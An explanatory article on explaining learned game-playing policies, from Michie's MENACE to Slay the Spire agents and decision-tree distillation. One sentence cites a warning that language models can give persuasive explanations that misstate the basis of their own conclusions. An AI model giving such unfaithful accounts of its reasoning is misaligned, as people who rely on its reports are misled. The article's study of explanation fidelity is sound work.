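# Extracting human-understandable explanations from learned game-playing policies

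## What is a learned game-playing policy, and what counts as explaining one?

A program that learns to play a game ends up with a policy, a rule that gives its move, or its probabilities over moves, in every position it can face. In most current programs, the policy is computed by a neural network, a long calculation with millions of adjustable numbers, and nobody can read a plan off those numbers. Explainable reinforcement learning is the field that tries to turn such a policy, or the games it produces, into something a person can follow.

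Human players could also benefit from such explanations. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from the AI company DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest Go players, by four games to one. Plaat (2026) reports in *Learning to Play* that Go players now study AlphaGo's games to try to learn from its unusual moves. The games record only the moves, so players have to work out the reasons for themselves.

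### A policy made of matchboxes

The basic terms can be illustrated with MENACE, a machine that the British researcher Donald Michie built around 1960 and described in *Experiments on the mechanization of game-learning* (1963). MENACE learned noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe) and consisted of 287 matchboxes. A position is the state of the game when a player has to move; here, it is which squares hold a nought, which hold a cross and which are empty. MENACE always moved first, and it had one box for each position it could face, counting rotations and mirror images as the same position. Each box had a drawing of its position on the front and coloured beads inside, with one colour for each distinct move. To find the machine's move, an operator shook the box for the current position, tilted it forwards and checked the colour of the bead that reached the front first.

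The beads are the policy. Textbooks write a policy as π(a | s), the probability of taking action a in state s. In MENACE this is simply the number of beads of colour a in box s, divided by all the beads in that box. (Some policies always give the same move in the same position. They are called deterministic, and need only π(s) = a.)

MENACE learned by adding and removing beads. In its first tournament against a human opponent, a win added three beads of the chosen colour to every box used in the game, a draw added one, and a defeat removed the bead that had been drawn. The opening box started with four beads each for corner, edge and centre, so MENACE chose each opening with probability one third. If it opened in the centre and won, the centre then had 7 of the 15 beads (47%), and if it lost, 3 of 11 (27%). Boxes for the machine's fourth move held only one bead of each colour, so a single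 defeat permanently removed a move from the box used. Michie wanted late moves to change fastest because he reasoned that the last choices before a defeat were probably most to blame.

This is reinforcement learning on a very small scale. The agent tries moves without being told which are right, and those that lead to reward become more likely. The total reward from a game is called the return. In a later version of the program, Michie scored a win as +1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1, and judged each result against the average of past results, so a draw counted as a good result for a side that usually lost.

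Unlike MENACE, most later agents also have a value estimate, which is a prediction of the return from a given position. If an agent wins half its games from some position and draws the rest, the value of that position on Michie's scale is 0.5. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2025) gives the two standard forms. The state value V(s) is the expected return from position s if the agent follows its policy. The action value Q(s, a) is the expected return if the agent first plays a and then follows its policy. An agent with good action values can choose the move with the highest one.

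Michie also had a Pegasus 2 computer play both sides, at about a game a second. When both sides learned, both played at a near-expert level after a few hundred games. This is an early form of self-play, in which an agent trains against copies of itself and so needs no human opponent or human games. Learning against an opponent that moved at random went less well, and neither of two runs reached faultless play. Michie thought the rewards and punishments were too strong, so the machine developed preferences too early and never entirely lost them. Some of these preferences came from accidents of its early games and had no basis in noughts and crosses. An explanation that gave a sound strategic reason for every move of such a player would be wrong about some of them.

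### From boxes to networks

Michie's design works only when there are few enough positions to list. Chess and Go have too many, so a neural network replaces the boxes. The network takes the position as a string of numbers, multiplies and adds them using its stored weights, and outputs a probability for each move, a value estimate, or both. Training adjusts the weights. Because the network uses the same weights for every position, training on one position changes the agent's response to others, which lets it play sensibly in positions that never came up in training.

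It is also why the network is so hard to read. In MENACE, each bead count belongs to one position and one move, whereas a weight in a network contributes a little to the output for almost every position and means nothing on its own. Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020), in *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, attribute the difficulty to a strategy spread implicitly over the policy's "continuous parameters". A researcher can print out every weight and still not understand the policy. Sequeira, Elenius and colleagues (2022), in *A Framework for Understanding and Visualizing Strategies of RL Agents*, point out that it is hard to tell what the agent has learned, what conditions affect its behaviour, or whether it can cope with a given situation.

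The network may not be the whole agent. The program that learned Atari video games from screen pixels in 2013 used only its network to choose actions. It computed a value for each action and took the highest-valued one. AlphaGo added a search over sequences of future moves. It used its networks to decide which sequences to explore and to evaluate the positions at the end of them, averaged the results for each move currently available, and played the move that did best. Plaat traces the pairing of a search function with an evaluation function to a design that Alan Turing proposed in the early 1950s. Deep Blue, which beat chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, also used this pairing.

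Suppose a program combines a network with search. The network puts 60% of its probability on a capture, but the search finds a refutation four moves deep, and the program plays a quieter move. An explanation of the network's preference would then explain a move the agent did not make. Whenever a program uses search, "the agent's decision" therefore needs to be defined, because it can mean either the network's initial preference or the move chosen after the search. A method that explains one may explain little about the other.

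### Description, advice and the decision rule

People who ask for an explanation of an agent may want a description of what it does, such as how it opens or when it attacks. They may instead want advice on what a person should do in a given position. Or they may want the agent's decision rule, meaning whatever in the position or inside the agent would change its choice if it were changed.

Work on StarCraft II, a real-time war game, is a good example of pure description. Sequeira and colleagues recorded an agent's battles as sequences of yes-or-no features (is the enemy stronger, are the agent's units advancing), grouped battles with similar patterns, and searched for short logical formulas to characterise each group. For instance, a formula might express the rule that under condition C the agent will eventually do A. The method uses only these records, not the agent's internal workings,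 and the researchers applied it in the same way to a trained network and to a program that experts had written by hand. Its output would be the same for any two agents that played the same way, even if they chose their moves by different means.

A chess experiment from the 1980s shows how much the three answers can differ. Ken Thompson of Bell Labs had computed a complete table for the ending of king and queen against king and two bishops, using exhaustive calculation rather than learning. For each of about 121 million arrangements of the pieces, the table gives whether White wins and in how many moves. *Semi-Automatic Methods of Knowledge Enhancement* (Michie and Hayes-Michie, 1988) reports that thirteen chess masters received one line of perfect play from the table, a 71-move win, and were asked to describe its main features. Three replied. One could find no particular phases. Another found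 three, of 10, 33 and 28 moves, in which White frees the king, slowly squeezes the black pieces from both sides, then drives them towards a corner. The third master put the boundaries at about moves 5, 24 and 60.

These may all be fair descriptions, since a reader can play through the moves and see them roughly fit. The sheepdog plan may also be useful advice, because it gives a player something to aim for. But the actual decision rule is to look up how long the win would take after each legal move and play the move with the smallest number. It doesn't use phases or squeezes. It also doesn't help anyone play the ending, because nobody can memorize 121 million table entries. The master who had marked the boundaries at moves 5, 24 and 60 wondered whether the phases were "really there", and concluded, "To teach, we shall devise patterns, real or imaginary."

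The example is clear only because people built the table and know exactly how it produces a move. Nobody knows in advance how a trained network chooses its moves. It is easy to write a plausible explanation of its play, but to find out whether the network actually decides that way, researchers have to alter the position or the network and check whether the chosen move changes.

Published surveys tend to classify the field differently. Saulières, who reviews more than 250 papers and finds no agreed classification, divides them by whether they explain the whole policy, one stretch of play, or a single action. This division is independent of the one above, because a person can ask for a description, advice, or the decision rule about either one move or an entire style of play.

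### Explaining afterwards, or building a policy that people can read

Explanation methods also differ in timing. *Post-hoc* methods try to explain an agent after it has been trained, often by policy distillation, which trains a simpler model to imitate the agent's choices. *Intrinsic* methods train the agent in a readable form from the start. *TREX* (2026), a paper on explaining agents that pursue several goals at once, gives decision trees and short programs as typical forms, and notes that they are readable because the policy's complexity is restricted. Among works that aim at an interpretable policy, Saulières counts 54 that learn one directly and 34 that fit a readable stand-in (a surrogate model) to an opaque agent.

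Ai and colleagues built MIPlain, a program that learns a policy for noughts and crosses in the form of logical rules. One rule uses the idea of a "pair", which is two marks of the same player in a line whose third square is empty. Under this rule, the first player looks for a move that leaves them with exactly two pairs and the opponent with none. Anyone who knows the game can see why this wins: the opponent can block only one of the two threats and has no pair of their own to complete first. A well-trained MENACE would also have plenty of beads on that move, but nothing in its boxes corresponds to a pair or a threat, so an observer would have to work out the idea by comparing positions.

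However, MIPlain could count pairs only because the researchers had built in that ability. An earlier version, given only the legal moves and a way to recognise a won or drawn game, also learned correct rules, but a person applying them has to look ahead through the opponent's replies. A policy's readability therefore depends partly on vocabulary that people supply beforehand, which is much easier to do for noughts and crosses than for Go.

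In an intrinsically interpretable policy, the text a person reads is the rule that picks the move. It explains only that agent, however, and the limit on its complexity may make it a weaker player. Post-hoc methods can be applied to the strongest agent available, but the explanation they produce is separate from the agent's decision rule. It may agree with the agent in most positions and still work differently, or it may disagree in exactly the positions that matter.

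### Michie's three criteria

In 1988 Michie proposed judging learning programs by what people can learn from them as well as by how they perform. *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning* (Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues, 2018) describes his three criteria. A program meets the *weak* criterion if its performance improves with more data. It meets the *strong* criterion if it also expresses what it has learned in symbolic form. It meets the *ultra-strong* criterion if it can teach what it has learned to a person, who then performs better than someone who has studied the same data alone. MENACE meets only the weak criterion, as does AlphaGo, which improved enormously with training but does not express what it learned in symbolic form.

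Michie and Michael Bain explained the reasoning behind the strong criterion in a paper included in the Michie and Hayes-Michie report. They wrote that until a machine can tell people what it has learned, "its learning is not going to seem very interesting". By telling, they meant giving clear and simple rules. "Mountainous compilations of selected facts" did not count, which rules out the endgame table.

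Expressing a policy in symbols is not enough to explain it. Michie's *Problem Decomposition and the Learning of Skills* discusses a decision tree that a computer induced from examples for the chess ending of king and pawn against king and rook, with the pawn one step from queening. Its 83 nodes were all explicit tests on the position, yet Michie called it "an end-game theory for Martians". Alen Shapiro then built a second version from the same 36 basic features, but added eight intermediate concepts that a chess master had named, arranged in four levels. Endgame specialists could put questions to this version, and they came away with the impression of a mind that understood the ending better than they did.

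The ultra-strong criterion deals with this by measuring how well people perform instead of inspecting the rules. People must play better after the lesson than they would have after studying the example games without any explanation, since study alone might have improved their play. Asking them whether they understood can't replace this test. *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (2025), a study of teaching with explanations from language models, warns that such reports may reflect how well people already knew the subject. Muggleton and colleagues ran the first experiment to meet the standard, on a task of classifying examples. Their participants failed to work out a concept from the examples but applied it correctly once they had the machine's definition. When Ai and colleagues ran the test on a game with the same structure as noughts and crosses, some machine-made lessons helped, but others left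 people playing worse than those who had learned unaided.

The criterion measures how useful an explanation is as advice. That may be sufficient for a program like MIPlain, because the rule it teaches is the rule it plays by. When another system writes the lesson, the lesson can differ from the rule the program plays by, and *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) warns that language models can produce persuasive explanations that misstate the basis of their own conclusions. A test of the pupils' play would not necessarily reveal such an error. If the sheepdog plan helped students win with a queen against two bishops, it would be good teaching but still wrong about how the table picks its moves.

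## What does counting an agent's choices show?

The simplest way to describe a policy is to record the agent's games and count its choices. This produces a frequency summary, a table of how often the agent attacks, heals or takes a certain card, either overall or within a stated kind of situation. Making one requires no access to the network's weights, and anyone who knows the game can read it. But quite different rules can produce the same numbers, so it is hard to decide what to conclude from them.

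### From recorded games to a table

The summary starts with recorded games and a note of which version of the agent played them and how it chose its moves. In tests, many agents play greedily, always making the move that the policy gives the highest probability.

The next step is to define the choice being counted and what to divide the count by. Suppose an agent takes a card every time it is offered, but the card is offered in only one game out of twenty. The card appears in only 5% of the agent's decks, which makes it look unpopular. However, its pick rate, the number of times taken divided by the number of times offered, is 100%.

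Once the choices are counted, the most informative step is to split the counts by features of the situation. In an invented example, a player who reaches a campfire can either heal or upgrade a card. Agent A upgrades whenever its health is above half and heals otherwise. Agent B ignores its health and upgrades at random 60% of the time. Each agent reaches 1,000 campfires, 600 of them with health above half.

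| Campfires counted | Agent A upgrades | Agent B upgrades |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 600 (60%) | about 600 (60%) |
| 600 with health above half | 600 (100%) | about 360 (60%) |
| 400 with health at half or below | 0 (0%) | about 240 (60%) |

The overall figure is the same for both agents, but splitting the counts by health separates them completely. This works only if the person counting thinks to split by health, and even then more than one rule may fit the table. For example, a hypothetical Agent C might upgrade during the first act of the game and heal afterwards. If C happens to have more than half its health at every first-act campfire and less than half at every later one, its table will look exactly like A's. More games of the same kind would not distinguish C from A, so somebody would have to put C in the first act with low health and see what it does.

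Splitting also leaves less data in each group. With 1,000 visits, a figure of 60% has a margin of error of about 3 percentage points from random variation alone. Splitting those visits by five yes-or-no features gives 32 groups of about 31 visits each, and the margin within a group grows to about 17 points.

### What two Slay the Spire agents choose

*Slay the Spire 2* is a single-player card game by Mega Crit, which released an early version in March 2026. The player picks one of six characters and climbs through about 50 floors in three acts, each ending in a boss fight. In a fight, the player draws cards from a deck and spends limited energy to play them. Losing any fight ends the run. The deck starts small and weak, and after most fights the player can add one of a few new cards or skip them all. Relics give permanent effects, and potions work once. At rest sites, the player usually either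 heals or upgrades a card. The highest difficulty, Ascension 10, ends with two boss fights in a row.

Two research groups trained agents for this game in 2026 and published unusually detailed accounts of what the agents choose. In *AlphaDefect*, Chen, Yu and Komiyama (2026) trained one network per character. With greedy play, their networks win 62% to 77% of runs at Ascension 10, while people who upload their games to the community site Spire Codex win 11% to 20%. *What an RL agent relearns, retains and overlooks* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes SpireZero, which wins 73% of runs on average with the five original characters.

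For AlphaDefect, Chen and colleagues counted the choices made outside combat in the last 4,608 test games of each character's training. Many of these games shared the same starting conditions, because the tests reused a fixed pool of between 192 and 1,000 random seeds, which determine the map and other chance events. Training also continued during this period, so each count combines the choices of a series of slightly different networks.

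The networks were offered cards 15 to 19 times per run and skipped 9% to 22% of the offers, more often after the first act. The table below also compares the networks with human players on Spire Codex. A rank correlation compares two orderings of the same cards, from most to least often taken, and is 1 if they are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated.

| Character | Offers skipped in Acts 1, 2, 3 | Rank correlation with players | Taken much more often (network / players) | Taken much less often (network / players) |
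|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defect | 4%, 12%, 14% | 0.70 | FTL (76% / 25%) | Darkness (1% / 28%) |
| Regent | 12%, 26%, 28% | 0.54 | Make It So (81% / 31%) | Sword Sage (0% / 31%) |
| Silent | 12%, 19%, 18% | 0.52 | Coolheaded (91% / 27%) | Knife Trap (0% / 38%) |
| Fool | 12%, 30%, 29% | 0.76 | Motif (92% / 37%) | Quiver (0% / 39%) |
| Ironclad | 10%, 30%, 30% | 0.47 | Stone Armor (85% / 19%) | Dark Embrace (1% / 41%) |
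| Necrobinder | 11%, 25%, 26% | 0.67 | Shroud (87% / 19%) | Capture Spirit (4% / 30%) |

The networks rank the cards roughly as people do, but their pick rates are far more extreme. They take most cards almost always or almost never. The same is true of the relics offered at the start of each act. Of the about 100 relics offered at least 100 times, each network had 5 to 8 that it always took and 25 to 32 that it never took.

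These extreme pick rates don't necessarily reflect strong preferences. If a network gives taking a card a probability of 51% and skipping it a probability of 49%, greedy play takes the card every time. Likewise, a pick rate of zero can come from a strong aversion or a very slight one. Chen and colleagues have released records of several thousand games with the probability the network gave to each option, so anyone could check how strong its preferences were. Human pick rates, by contrast, can hide strong individual preferences. If half of all players always take a card and the other half never do, the overall pick rate is 50%, although no individual player is undecided.

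When the networks either upgraded or healed at a rest site, they upgraded between 44% (the Fool) and 63% (the Ironclad) of the time. These are overall figures, like the 60% in the campfire example, and they leave just as much unexplained.

### Health, potions and gold

Wang and colleagues did split the rest-site choices, using 300 recorded games per character. They found that SpireZero's agents heal when hurt, upgrade when healthy, and become more cautious before the final bosses. This rules out a fixed random mixture like Agent B's. The counts don't show whether the agents respond to health itself or to something that tends to go with it, such as how badly the last few fights went.

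Similar counts cover the rest of what the paper calls the agent's economy. In events that offer a reward in exchange for health, the agents accept more often the healthier they are. They spend their gold on cards early in the run and on relics later. For each character, there is a particular starting card that the agents most often pay to remove. Nobody programmed these habits in; the reward was 1 for a win, plus small bonuses for each floor climbed and each act boss beaten. An agent trained for nearly a billion decisions without the bonuses played equally well.

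To put a price on potions, the researchers used the agent's value estimate (its predicted return). For each fight, they took the change in that estimate from start to finish and fitted it to the health and potions the agent had used:

ΔV = β_h × Δhealth + β_p × Δpotions

Here β_h is the effect of one health point on the estimate and β_p is the effect of one potion, so a potion is worth β_p / β_h health points. With made-up effects of 0.002 for a health point and 0.016 for a potion, a potion would be worth 8 health points. In SpireZero, a potion's value in health points rises by more than half between the first act and the third. Wang and colleagues link the increase to the remaining fights becoming fewer and harder.

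A player could use this description as a rough guide to when a potion is worth saving, but there are two reasons for caution. First, the regression treats health and potions as the only things that change during a fight. Surviving a difficult fight should itself raise the estimate, and difficult fights are also where an agent loses the most health and uses the most potions. Both coefficients would absorb some of that effect, and their ratio could move either way. Second, the ratio comes from the agent's predictions, while a separate output of the network picks the moves. The predictions are good. If we randomly choose one run that the agent goes on to win and one that it goes on to lose, the estimate on entering the final bosses is higher for the winning run 93% of the time. But an agent can predict the value of a potion accurately without using that prediction to decide whether to drink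 one.

### Why the two comparisons with people don't match up

Wang and colleagues also compared their agents with human players and found rank correlations between 0.18 and 0.58, depending on the character. AlphaDefect's were between 0.47 and 0.76. We can't conclude from these figures that SpireZero plays less like a human than AlphaDefect, or that agents in general resemble average players more than good ones.

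The two correlations are hard to compare, mainly because the human players differ. Chen and colleagues used players of every level, whereas Wang and colleagues used only those who win more than 75% of their runs. The agents differ as well, so a gap between the correlations could come from the agents or the players. The papers also include cards by different rules. AlphaDefect's figures cover 53 to 86 cards per character, each offered at least 50 times to the network and 200 times to players. SpireZero's cover about 400 cards across the characters and come from far fewer games. Rarely offered cards have noisy pick rates, and noise pulls a correlation towards zero even where the underlying preferences agree. A fair test would compare one agent with both groups of players, using the same cards and the same version of the game.

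A high correlation with human choices doesn't mean that an agent plays better. AlphaDefect's Ironclad network agrees least with human players but wins 68% of its runs, compared with 62% for its Fool network, which agrees most.

### Is a low pick rate a verdict on the card?

A player who learns that a very strong agent never takes the card Knife Trap will probably stop taking it too. Whether that is a good choice depends on why the agent avoids the card. The agent may have tried it often enough to find out that it is weak, or it may never have learned to use it.

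SpireZero takes cards that are useful on their own at least as often as strong players do, but it almost never takes cards that pay off only in combination with others. Strong players take the best known of these combination cards a third to a half of the time. Wang and colleagues used the rules text and community strategy guides to decide which cards belong to this group, so the grouping involves some human judgement. They also looked at the 34 cards that AlphaDefect takes least in comparison with people. SpireZero neglects most of these too, including every one that depends on other cards.

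Two strong agents with different networks and inputs have learned to avoid the same cards, which could be independent confirmation that the cards are bad. Chen and colleagues also found that pushing their Defect network towards a particular type of deck lowered its win rate by 6 to 12 percentage points. That drop may reflect a lack of practice, since a network that has practised with one kind of deck would probably play another badly at first, however good the other deck might be in experienced hands.

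The agents may instead agree because both learn from their own games. Suppose that taking card A by itself lowers the chance of winning by 1 percentage point, and that adding its partner B later raises it by 9. If the agent adds B in a fraction p of the games where it takes A, then taking A changes its chance of winning by 9p − 1 points on average. Early in training, the agent has no reason to add B, so p might be 5%. Taking A then lowers its chance of winning by about half a point, and training makes the agent take A less often. An experienced player who deliberately looks for B might add it 40% of the time and gain 2.6 points. In this invented example, the agent correctly learns that taking A has made it win less often, but that does not mean A is a bad card.

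The best evidence comes from a variant of AlphaDefect's network for the Silent, a character who can build decks around poison or around small knives called Shivs. The standard network rarely uses Shiv cards. For the variant, Chen and colleagues reconstructed situations from human players' games, with the player's deck, relics, potions and health, and trained the network from there. The network chose its own moves instead of imitating the players, but with decks it would never have built. Training also favoured fights where the deck contained cards the network had rarely played. The researchers later removed the human data and continued training only on the network's own games.

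The finished variant uses both poison and Shiv cards. It picks Phantom Blades and Accuracy, two typical Shiv cards, about 30% of the time. It wins 72.7% of its runs, against 71.3% for the standard network, a difference well within the margin of error. A network can therefore use Shiv cards and win about as often, so the standard network's low pick rate was not reliable evidence that the cards are weak. These results don't show that Shiv decks are better, and with only one training run of each kind, some of the difference in style may be luck. A human player can safely conclude from the standard network's low pick rate only that the Silent can win without these cards.

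SpireZero gives two further examples of pick rates that depended on what the agent had experienced as well as on how good the card was. Wang and colleagues made one agent take every card from a family of related cards, which includes Dark Embrace, in half of its training games. In the other half, where it could choose freely, the agent then began to take these cards too. It started with the one that works alone and took up Dark Embrace last, once its deck held the cards that Dark Embrace works with. The main agent kept refusing another card, Forgotten Ritual, even after the researchers restored the card's stronger rule, under which the agent used to take it.

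### Keeping the order of events

Counting an agent's choices doesn't show their order. A table of counts lists "collects power-ups" and "kills ghosts" in separate rows, but a Pacman player also wants to know that the power-up has to come first. Vadakattu, Blom and Pearce (2023), in *Strategy Extraction in Single-agent Games*, look for sequences of events that regularly lead up to a chosen result.

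To find out how a trained agent kills ghosts, the researchers collect 100 stretches of play that end with a kill and 100 games in which an agent moving at random never kills one. They shorten the random games to similar lengths, because a long enough random game contains almost every event. They score each event by taking the share of successful stretches that contain it and subtracting the share of random games that do, with negative scores set to zero. A power-up that appears in all the successful stretches and in 20% of the random games scores 0.8. After discarding events that score below 0.1, such as ordinary moves, they compare the remaining sequences in pairs with the Smith–Waterman algorithm, which biologists use to find similar stretches in two strings of DNA. The events that two sequences share, in the same order, form a candidate strategy.

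In Pacman this gave "collect power-up, kill ghost" in all 50 repetitions. In Dungeon Crawler, where the player must find a key and leave through a door, "collect key, unlock door" appeared in 68% of repetitions. Every repetition also produced a longer version, in which the agent collects a sword, collects the key and kills a monster, in varying order, before unlocking the door. The agent doesn't need to collect the sword or kill the monster to open the door, but it earns points for both, so it usually does them before leaving. A random player seldom does. Comparison with a random player picks out whatever a competent player does more often, whether or not it contributes to the result. Vadakattu and colleagues did not give the sequences to people, so it is unknown whether they would help beginners or mislead them into thinking the sword is necessary.

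The StarCraft II formulas of Sequeira and colleagues can express more than the order of events. One of their two templates states that at some point a condition holds, and from the next step the agent performs a certain action for at least a given share of a given number of steps. The template uses a minimum share because a trained agent rarely does anything without exception. A formula requiring an attack at every step would be false if the agent attacked on 95% of them. The other template describes an action that continues until the agent reaches a goal. A program fills in the templates with every combination of conditions, actions and goals from a list, and checks how often each formula is true.

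This method, too, uses a random player for comparison. If a formula is true in a fraction p of the agent's battles and a fraction q of the random player's, and p is larger than q, its score is

D = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

which is zero when p and q are equal and grows as they move apart. A formula that is true of nearly every battle, whoever is playing, therefore scores close to nothing.

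One of the two players studied followed hand-written rules, so the program's description of it can be compared with those rules. One rule was to attack the enemy's command centre with aircraft alone whenever aircraft were available. In one group of 207 battles, the program found that once aircraft were present, they targeted the command centre for the next 60 steps. This was true of every battle in the group and of almost none of the random player's battles. The description was a looser match for the rule to do nothing when no other rule applied. The program found that the ground units stayed idle for 200 steps when there was no enemy starport (a building whose capture provides aircraft). This was true in 44% of the relevant battles, and it describes only one circumstance in which the rule tends to apply.

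The researchers chose the list of features partly with the hand-written rules in mind, so it included the right features for describing that player, which helped produce the good match. Nobody knows which features are right for describing the trained agent. That agent destroyed the command centre in 13% of its battles, against 52% for the hand-written player, and the formulas for it were less consistent. Its play may have been less coherent, as the researchers think, but the list may also have lacked the features the agent was responding to. The researchers did not test whether the formulas helped people predict or understand either player.

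### Choosing which moments to show

Instead of describing play in symbols, a summary can show a few selected moments on video. Watching complete games takes a long time, and most of what happens in them is routine. HIGHLIGHTS, a system by Amir and Amir, picks moments in which the choice of action matters most to the agent. As Sequeira and Gervasio (2020), in *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, describe it, the importance of a situation is the largest difference between the agent's action values there:

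I(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a)

where Q(s, a) is the action value of a in situation s. Suppose Pacman is in an empty corridor, and the agent expects 310 points from going left and 305 from going right. The importance is 5. With a ghost on the right, the values might be 300 and 40, and the importance 260. A drawback of the formula is that a single terrible option is enough to make a moment important, even if no player would consider that option. The agent's action values also have to be reasonably accurate, or the system will select the wrong moments.

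In a user study, Amir and Amir showed people highlights of three Pacman agents with different amounts of training. According to Sequeira and Gervasio, viewers judged the agents' relative ability more accurately from these highlights than from other kinds of summary. But highlights tend to show an agent at its best, so Sequeira and Gervasio asked whether they also reveal its weaknesses.

They selected clips in several other ways. Some showed the situations the agent met most or least often. Others showed situations in which its choices were most or least predictable, measured by how evenly it had spread them over the available actions. This measure is 0 if the agent always chose the same action and 1 if it used all actions equally. Other clips showed high points and low points. A high point is a situation the agent valued at least as highly as every situation that could come next, and a low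 point is one it valued no more highly than any of those. The last kind of clip followed the agent's most likely route from a low point to a high point.

The test game was a version of Frogger, in which a frog must cross a road and then a river by jumping on logs. The researchers built three agents with known characteristics. "Optimized" played well. "High-vision" noticed cars from so far away that it crossed the road too cautiously and often ran out of moves. "Fear-water" was penalized 10,000 points for dying in the river, compared with 200 for the other agents, and learned never to jump onto a log. It stayed on the grass between the road and the river until a car hit it or it ran out of moves.

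The analysis covered 77 people. Each saw six of eleven kinds of summary, always with all three agents side by side, and believed the players were human. Their tasks included saying where in the game each player usually spent its time. For some of the summaries, the table gives the distance between their answers and the truth, from 0 (a perfect match) to 1 (the largest possible difference).

| Clips shown | Optimized | High-vision | Fear-water |
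|---|---|---|---|
| Most frequent situations | 0.03 | 0.55 | 0.07 |
| Rarest situations | 0.05 | 0.77 | 0.57 |
| Least predictable choices | 0.37 | 0.04 | 0.18 |
| High points | 0.09 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Low points | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.03 |
| One clip of each of six kinds | 0.22 | 0.11 | 0.18 |

Every summary made from a single kind of clip misled viewers about at least one agent. Summaries of high points gave a fair picture of the agent that played well but a poor picture of the two that didn't. The six-clip mixture was never the best summary, but it was never badly wrong, so it is a sensible choice when an agent's faults aren't known in advance. It was also longer than the others, most of which had four clips, so some of its advantage may come from showing more.

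Viewers also rated whether each player needed help and could reach advanced levels. For Fear-water, the distance between their ratings and the truth was 0.98 or 0.99 with every kind of summary. These high distances probably result from the measure rather than from viewers failing to recognise a hopeless player. The measure compares whole distributions, and Fear-water's true results had no spread because it lost all three lives on the first level in every game. People's ratings always vary somewhat, so they would have been as far from the truth whatever the viewers thought.

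The question of where each player needed more practice has a different problem. The researchers used the number of deaths in each part of the game to determine the correct answer. Fear-water never died in the river because it never went in. A viewer who saw the frog waiting on the grass and concluded that it needed to practise the river would have understood the agent's weakness, but the scoring would have marked that answer wrong.

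## Can a decision tree reproduce the policy?

A decision tree gives a move for a new position, unlike counts and clips, which describe games that an agent has already played. The tree is a flow chart of yes-or-no questions about the position, and every route through it ends in a move. If a tree makes the same moves as a trained network, people can read the tree instead of the network, and could play from it by hand.

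Most such trees come from policy distillation, which trains a tree to imitate an already trained network. In small games, a tree with a few dozen splits often scores as well as the network. But it sometimes gets that score with different moves, which is a problem for anyone using the tree to explain the network's policy.

### Fitting a tree to a teacher

In the video game Pong, for example, two players move paddles up and down to return a ball. The researcher lets the trained network play and records each position as a list of features, such as the heights of the ball and the paddle, together with the move the network chose. A standard algorithm can then turn this table of examples into a tree.

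The usual algorithm, CART, looks for the question that best separates the moves. It measures how mixed a group of examples is with

impurity = 1 − Σ pₖ²

where pₖ is the share of the group with move k. Suppose there are 100 positions, and the network moved up in 50 and down in 50. The impurity is 1 − 0.5² − 0.5² = 0.5. Asking whether the ball is above the paddle might give two groups of 50, one with 45 ups and 5 downs and the other with the reverse. Each then has an impurity of 1 − 0.9² − 0.1² = 0.18. Asking whether the ball is moving left might leave both groups evenly mixed, at 0.5. CART tries every feature and every cutoff, keeps the question with the lowest average impurity, and repeats the search within each group until it reaches a size limit. The final groups are the leaves of the tree, and each leaf gives the most common move in its group. A tree with K leaves has K − 1 questions,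 so 2K − 1 nodes in total.

The finished tree's fidelity is the share of positions in which it makes the same move as the teacher. Fidelity depends on the set of positions used, so the same tree can have high fidelity on one set and low fidelity on another.

A computed poker strategy can serve as the teacher in place of a network. The student can also be another neural network, in which case distillation may improve play but leaves the policy as hard to read as before. For AlphaDefect's Defect character, Chen and colleagues averaged the policies of several earlier versions of the network and trained one new network to match the average. The new network's win rate was 6.4 percentage points higher than that of the version it started from, though its design also differed slightly. A student with an unchanged design gained 3.5 points. For the Regent, distillation made no measurable difference.

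### When mistakes lead to unfamiliar positions

Training a student only on the teacher's own games is called behaviour cloning. Its weakness is that those games contain only positions the teacher reaches. A good Pong player keeps the paddle near the ball, so there will be hardly any examples with the ball at the top of the screen and the paddle at the bottom. A single mistake by the tree can create such a position. Because the tree was trained on few relevant examples, it is likely to make another mistake there and reach a position even less like those in its training data.

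Li, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Neural-to-Tree Policy Distillation with Policy Improvement Criterion*, cite a bound on how quickly losses can build up. If the student errs in a fraction ε of the positions the teacher reaches, and can lose at most 1 point per move, then over T moves it may lose up to T²ε points more than the teacher. Roughly, the chance of a first mistake during the game is at most Tε, and that mistake can cause losses on up to T moves. With 100 moves and an error rate of one in a thousand, the bound is 10 points. If each mistake affected only one move, the expected loss would be at most 0.1 points.

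Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proposed a remedy called DAgger (dataset aggregation). The first round is ordinary behaviour cloning. In each later round the student plays, and the teacher gives the move it would have made in each position the student reached. The researcher adds these examples to the earlier ones and fits a new student. The dataset soon includes the student's typical mistakes and the teacher's ways of recovering from them. In their tests, DAgger did better than earlier methods on a kart-racing game, with a person as the teacher, and on Super Mario Bros., with a near-optimal planning program as the teacher.

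*Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest comparison, with about 40,000 trained students, including trees, simple formulas and very small networks. DAgger produced students that scored higher than those from behaviour cloning on both simple control problems and simulated robots.

### VIPER

DAgger treats every disagreement with the teacher as equally bad. In Pong, though, the paddle's direction hardly matters while the ball is far away but matters a great deal just before the ball arrives. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) introduces VIPER, a method that accounts for this difference.

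They define the loss from a student's move a in position s as

loss = V(s) − Q(s, a)

where V and Q are the teacher's state value and action value. This is the amount by which the expected return falls if the student makes this one move and the teacher plays the rest of the game. Bastani and colleagues prove that adding up these losses over the student's own games gives, on average, exactly the difference between the teacher's return and the student's.

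CART normally counts mistakes and takes no account of their cost. VIPER therefore gives each position a weight equal to the cost of the worst available move:

w(s) = V(s) − min Q(s, a)

If the teacher always plays its highest-valued move, this is the same quantity that HIGHLIGHTS uses to choose its clips. In the earlier Pacman example, VIPER would draw the position next to the ghost 52 times as often as the empty corridor when it prepares the examples for the tree. The method then works as follows:

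1. The teacher plays a number of games and supplies a move for every position.
2. VIPER adds these examples to the collection.
3. It draws a new training set from the collection, choosing positions in proportion to their weights.
4. CART fits a tree to this training set.
5. The new tree plays the next batch of games, the teacher supplies its own move for every position, and the process returns to step 2.

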